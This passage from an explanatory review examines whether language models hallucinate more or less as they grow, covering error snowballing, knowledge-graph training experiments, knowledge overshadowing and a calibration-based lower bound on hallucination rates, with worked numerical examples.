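| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 |

The chance that an error was followed by another fell from 0.80 to 0.50 as the models got larger. The chance of an error after a supported claim fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio of the first chance to the second rose. Chakrabarti takes this rise as evidence that errors compound more in larger models, but both chances fell, and the difference between them hardly changed from 1.7 billion parameters upwards.

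The ratio can also exceed 1 without any error causing another. Suppose a model gets 10% of claims wrong on familiar topics and 50% on obscure ones, writes equally often about both, and makes each error independently. An unsupported claim is then more likely to come from an answer on an obscure topic, where the next claim is also more likely to be wrong:

- Error after an unsupported claim: (0.1² + 0.5²) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.43
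- Error after a supported claim: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.24

The ratio is about 1.8, slightly higher than for the 8-billion-parameter model. Using only mixed answers reduces this problem but does not remove it, because many answers on both kinds of topic would contain at least one error and one correct claim.

The pattern did not depend on random sampling. With greedy decoding on 32 prompts, the ratio was still higher in the largest model tested this way (1.79 at 14 billion parameters) than in the smallest (1.43), although it was higher still at 4 billion parameters (2.14).

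### The proposed mechanism

Chakrabarti's explanation for snowballing has three steps:

1. The model reaches a point where several continuations seem plausible, such as different birth years, and the decoding rule selects a wrong one.
2. The program appends the wrong token to the text. The model computes every later probability from text that now contains the error.
3. The next words follow easily from the false statement, so the model's uncertainty returns to normal even though the text is on the wrong track.

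To measure this, Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is:

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

Here p is the probability from the model under test and q the probability from the stronger model. Suppose the tested model gives two birth years a probability of 0.5 each, while the stronger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The disagreement is −0.59 for the first year and 1.61 for the second, with a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 1.21. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" because it reflects how much the disagreement depends on which token the decoding rule selects.

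At the first unsupported claim in an answer, the model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the stronger model both jumped. The extra uncertainty halved in less than one token, while the standard deviation of the disagreement took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. A program that detects hallucinations from the model's own uncertainty could therefore miss errors that follow the first one. The pattern also appeared when Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, from a different developer, as the stronger model.

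The average squared disagreement is the sum of the squared mean and the variance. Both parts shrank in absolute terms between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The paper nevertheless presents risk as worsening with size, because the variance shrank more slowly and its share of the total rose from 31% to 49%.

#### Reducing the variance

To find out whether this variance causes later errors, Chakrabarti changed the model's probabilities while it was writing. Whenever the stronger model favoured a token that the first model rated unusually low, the program adjusted the probabilities for two tokens:

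New probability ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The squared term makes tokens less likely if their disagreement is far above or below the mean μ. The program set λ to reduce the variance by a fixed amount, and ν to keep the mean unchanged.

In six models from the three families, this lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. In Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the share fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by no more than 10%, so leaving out content does not explain the improvement. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models.

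This is the best evidence in the paper that a few tokens can affect the accuracy of what follows. The size of the effect is less certain, because the tests on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 used only 20 to 23 answers per model, and the reported reductions come from the best setting for each model, which Chakrabarti chose after seeing the results. The method also needs a stronger model running alongside, so it is not a practical way to prevent hallucinations. Some of the stronger model's knowledge may reach the answer, even with the mean held fixed, because that model decides when to intervene and which tokens to make less likely.

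The experiment does not show that the problem grows with model size either. The reduction in Qwen3 was about 16 percentage points at 4 billion parameters, 22 at 8 billion and 13 at 14 billion.

In another test, Chakrabarti intervened only between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. These figures are hard to interpret because the test included only cases where the second claim was unsupported. At 8 billion parameters, the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of these claims, but half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are supported even without it. Generating the second claim again without intervening might have worked just as well.

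#### How far to trust the labels

Nobody checked a sample of Claude's labels by hand in this study. Obeso and colleagues checked a sample from a similar system, in which Claude searched the web to verify names, dates and citations. Its labels matched a human's in 84% of 50 cases. In a test with deliberate errors, the system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

A checker that wrongly rejects the same share of true claims throughout an answer would make the relative rise in errors look smaller, especially in large models with few real errors. But wrong rejections may become more common towards the end of an answer. A model that has used up the well-known facts about a subject moves on to obscure ones, and a web search finds less about those. In the five-sentence paragraphs that Guan and colleagues studied, human checkers found no evidence for or against at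 least a quarter of the sentences. On WildHallucinations, Claude checked claims against a fixed set of web pages for each subject, and any claim that did not appear in them counted as unsupported. Some of the apparent decline in accuracy could therefore come from later claims being harder to check.

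## Experiments that control the training data

Web searches leave some claims unresolved, and obscure claims are the hardest to settle. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on facts they have chosen. A program can then compare each answer with the training set, so no annotator has to search for evidence. The comparison also shows whether a fact the model got wrong was in its training data. However, these models and their data are much smaller and simpler than those used in practice.

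### Models trained on a knowledge graph

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) used a Google database that stores facts as triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as an album, "has the track" and a song title. They turned each triplet into a short string and trained language models to predict it token by token. To test a model, they gave it a subject and predicate and had it complete the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects that the training data listed for that pair, so any track listed for an album was correct.

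The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters. The smallest dataset contained about 6.5 million triplets, the next 65 million and the largest 556 million. Training lasted up to 200 passes through the smallest dataset, 20 through the middle one and two through the largest.

Among models trained on the same data, larger and longer-trained ones generally hallucinated less. Adding data without changing the model size or the number of passes over the data led to more hallucinations, because each triplet was a new fact to memorise and knowing one rarely helped with another. A model needed at least 20 passes to get close to its lowest hallucination rate, whereas developers usually train on ordinary text for one or a few passes.

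With ordinary sampling, the largest and longest-trained model got about 5% of its training facts wrong even on the smallest dataset. Greedy decoding reduced the rate to about 1.5%, so roughly 70% of the errors came from sampling and not from missing knowledge. However, it also made the model name fewer of the correct objects when there were several, such as a paper's authors.

Reaching a 5% hallucination rate took a model about ten times as large as the size then considered optimal for that amount of training. That optimal size came from a 2022 rule by Hoffmann and colleagues for getting the best predictions from a given computing budget. On facts missing from the training data, every model hallucinated at least half the time, and more passes through that data eventually raised the rate.

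### Storage space and repetition

Part of the effect of size is simply storage. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates of what a model can store at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Taking the lower figure, we can work out the space available for each triplet:

| Parameters | 6.5 million triplets | 65 million triplets |
|---|---|---|
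| 3.15 million | 1 bit | 0.1 bits |
| 1.61 billion | 495 bits | 49 bits |

A birth date within a known century takes about 15 bits, so the smallest model could not memorise even the smallest dataset, while the largest had more than enough capacity to do so. With ten times as much data, capacity was tight even for the largest model, since names and song titles can take more than 49 bits.

To learn a fact, a model needs to see it often enough as well as have the capacity to store it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a test that mixed invented facts into the pre-training text of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. A larger model may need fewer exposures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports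 that larger models memorised random sequences faster, and that their storage capacity grew in proportion to their parameter count, though at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) disputes that storage grows in proportion to size. It argues that earlier studies found this pattern because they trained models too little and tried too few settings for them to reach their limit on large datasets. If so, training limits a model's knowledge more, and the number of parameters less, than the table suggests.

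### When data grow along with the model

Developers often enlarge the model and its training data together, and in the experiment by Hron and colleagues these changes had opposite effects. Unlike the triplets, ordinary text repeats facts. Ten times as much text contains many more mentions of well-known facts, which a model then learns better, but also many obscure facts that appear only once or twice. A larger model trained on more text could therefore do better on any fixed list of questions and still make mistakes about more subjects that it has only half learned.

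Models trained on the same data, such as those in the Pythia suite, avoid this complication. The knowledge-graph results predict that the larger ones will make fewer errors on facts in that data.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for both effects in real models. They asked 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic checker compared the references with publication records, and an AI model judged their relevance. The resulting quality score, from 0 to 1, roughly followed this equation:

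Quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the equation predicts a score of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. Increasing the model's size tenfold raises the predicted score as much as increasing the number of works about 1,600-fold.

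The largest models still did badly on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not one of the 16, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works.

Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Obscure papers are harder to confirm, and in a comparison with human reviewers, all 17 of the checker's mistakes were failures to verify real papers. Although this works against larger models, the share of unverified references fell from 42% for the 8B model to 13% for the 405B model.

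The equation accounts for only 60% of the variation in scores. Smith and colleagues also had no access to the training data, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in for how often a topic appeared in it.

### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag their models' hallucinations, and concluded that those of larger models are harder to detect. Their main measure combines recall (the share of hallucinations that the detector flags) and precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations). Detectors scored lowest on the largest, longest-trained models.

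However, precision falls automatically when hallucinations become rarer. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 5% of correct answers, whichever model wrote them:

| Per 1,000 answers | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 500 | 50 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 25 | 47.5 |
| Precision | 94% | 46% |

The detector is equally good at telling true answers from false ones in both cases, but more than half of its warnings about the larger model are false alarms. The paper mistakenly says that its measure does not depend on how common hallucinations are, although it acknowledges elsewhere that the imbalance strongly affected the detectors. Warnings about the larger model are still less reliable for a user, but this does not establish that the model's individual errors were more convincing or harder to recognise.

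### Common facts that displace rarer ones

Larger models did worse in another controlled experiment. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of facts that share most of their wording, but where one is much more common in the training data. They found that the common fact can displace the rarer one, even when the model has seen both.

In one of their examples, a model completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. The error arises as follows:

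1. In the training text, most sentences about famous people in North Korea lead to Kim's name.
2. The model learns a strong link between the shared words and that name.
3. Only the word "singer" calls for a different answer, and its influence is too weak. The model responds almost as if the word were missing.

To measure this, the team divided two rates:

R = HR / RR

HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer question, and RR is how often it gives that answer to the question where it is correct. R is HR divided by RR, so if a model names Kim for 45% of questions about singers and 90% of questions about leaders, R is 0.5.

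They trained models on random token sequences, so that no other knowledge could interfere, and varied three quantities. P is how many times more often the common fact appears. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the two facts, which is 7 for the singer example, because "singer" is one of seven words. S is the number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion. The results followed three equations of the same form:

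- R(P) = α log(P / P₀)
- R(L) = β log(L / L₀)
- R(S) = γ log(S / S₀)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, R increases by the same amount each time model size doubles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and merge rare facts into similar common ones.

The rarer fact is often still stored in the model. The team devised a decoding method that hides words in the prompt one at a time to find the word the model neglects, then favours answers that depend on that word. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on the synthetic data from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training.

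The evidence on size is less clear than the equation suggests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same effect, gave R for individual models on synthetic data:

| Model | Parameters | Common fact 10 times as frequent | 100 times as frequent | Average of four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
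| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

Within the Pythia family, the average barely changed from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then rose by about 4 points. When the common fact was 100 times as frequent, the largest Pythia model had a lower rate than the smallest. The clearest increase comes from comparing Pythia with other families, which differ from it in more than size.

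### Why both experiments can be right

The two experiments measured different errors. In the knowledge graph, each triplet appeared once per pass, so no fact was more frequent than another, and any wrong object counted as an error. The overshadowing experiments made one fact in each pair much more frequent and counted only one particular wrong answer. In this invented example, two models answer questions about the rarer fact:

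| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 40% |
| The common fact's answer | 30% | 57% |
| Some other wrong answer | 50% | 3% |
| Recall of the common fact (RR) | 60% | 95% |
| R | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The larger model makes fewer errors overall (60% versus 80%), but R rises because in nearly all its remaining errors it gives the common fact's answer. A small model that has learned neither fact well gives more varied wrong answers, which R leaves out.

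Training text contains facts that simply take space to store and rare facts that closely resemble famous ones. Larger models should do better on the first kind but may do worse on the second. In the results for scholarly references, larger models recalled more of the rarely cited papers, which suggests that the benefit of size is usually greater than the harm.

Overshadowing probably contributes little to the hard-to-verify claims of 2022. It tends to replace an obscure answer with a famous one, and annotators can usually refute a false claim about somebody famous.

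### A lower bound that does not depend on size

Some errors would remain even if a model had unlimited storage. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. Nobody could work out an arbitrary fact, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, from other facts.

The proof starts from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. By a classic result in statistics, their share of the training statements is a good estimate of how many future statements from the same source will be new to the model. If 20% of the training statements are such facts, about 20% of future statements will be new.

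A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements occur in real text. A calibrated model therefore devotes about 20% of its output to new statements. But it cannot tell which new statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. The simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

Hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F / H − 7 / √n

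- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.
- C is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1.
- F / H is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones.
- n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact.

Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, miscalibration is 0.02, and there are a million false statements for every true one:

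0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.173

At least 17% of the model's statements would be false. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, and the proof covers any training method. A larger model can make fewer errors on facts it has seen several times, but it can't go below this minimum while it stays calibrated. Size can affect the minimum only indirectly, for example if developers train larger models on text with a different share of facts that appear once.

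The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt. The bound does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums, and has little bearing on well-known publications, which usually appear many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause of invented references, which fits the improvement with size that Smith and colleagues found.

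For the bound to be useful, false statements must also be extremely numerous. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term would be 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound would be useless. A later proof from OpenAI covers such cases and allows for prompts. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

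The bound applies to the new statements a model produces when it writes freely, so it does not conflict with the knowledge-graph experiment, where the best model got only 5% of its training facts wrong. Each of those facts appeared once per pass, but the model had seen it many times over many passes. On unseen facts, the models in that experiment were wrong at least half the time.

#### Tests and extensions of the bound

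Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned four larger models, including T5-small and T5-large, on invented biographies. T5-large is about twelve times the size of T5-small, so this is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on model size.

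They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a few training examples many times. With T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, because the model became more likely to write facts it had learned well. The two GPT-2 models improved by 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved under similar assumptions that a model which assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem.

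#### The option to abstain

The main objection to the bound is that a model does not have to state a fact. The paper from OpenAI points out that a model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know" or only repeats error-free training text. Both kinds of model are poor at predicting ordinary text, which is what pre-training rewards, so the bound applies to a model fresh from pre-training but not to every possible chatbot.

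Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable, because later training can reduce it at the expense of calibration. Pre-training is unlikely to teach a model to abstain, since writers rarely start to state a fact and then admit they don't know it. Developers have to add this behavior through tuning, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" discourage them from doing so.
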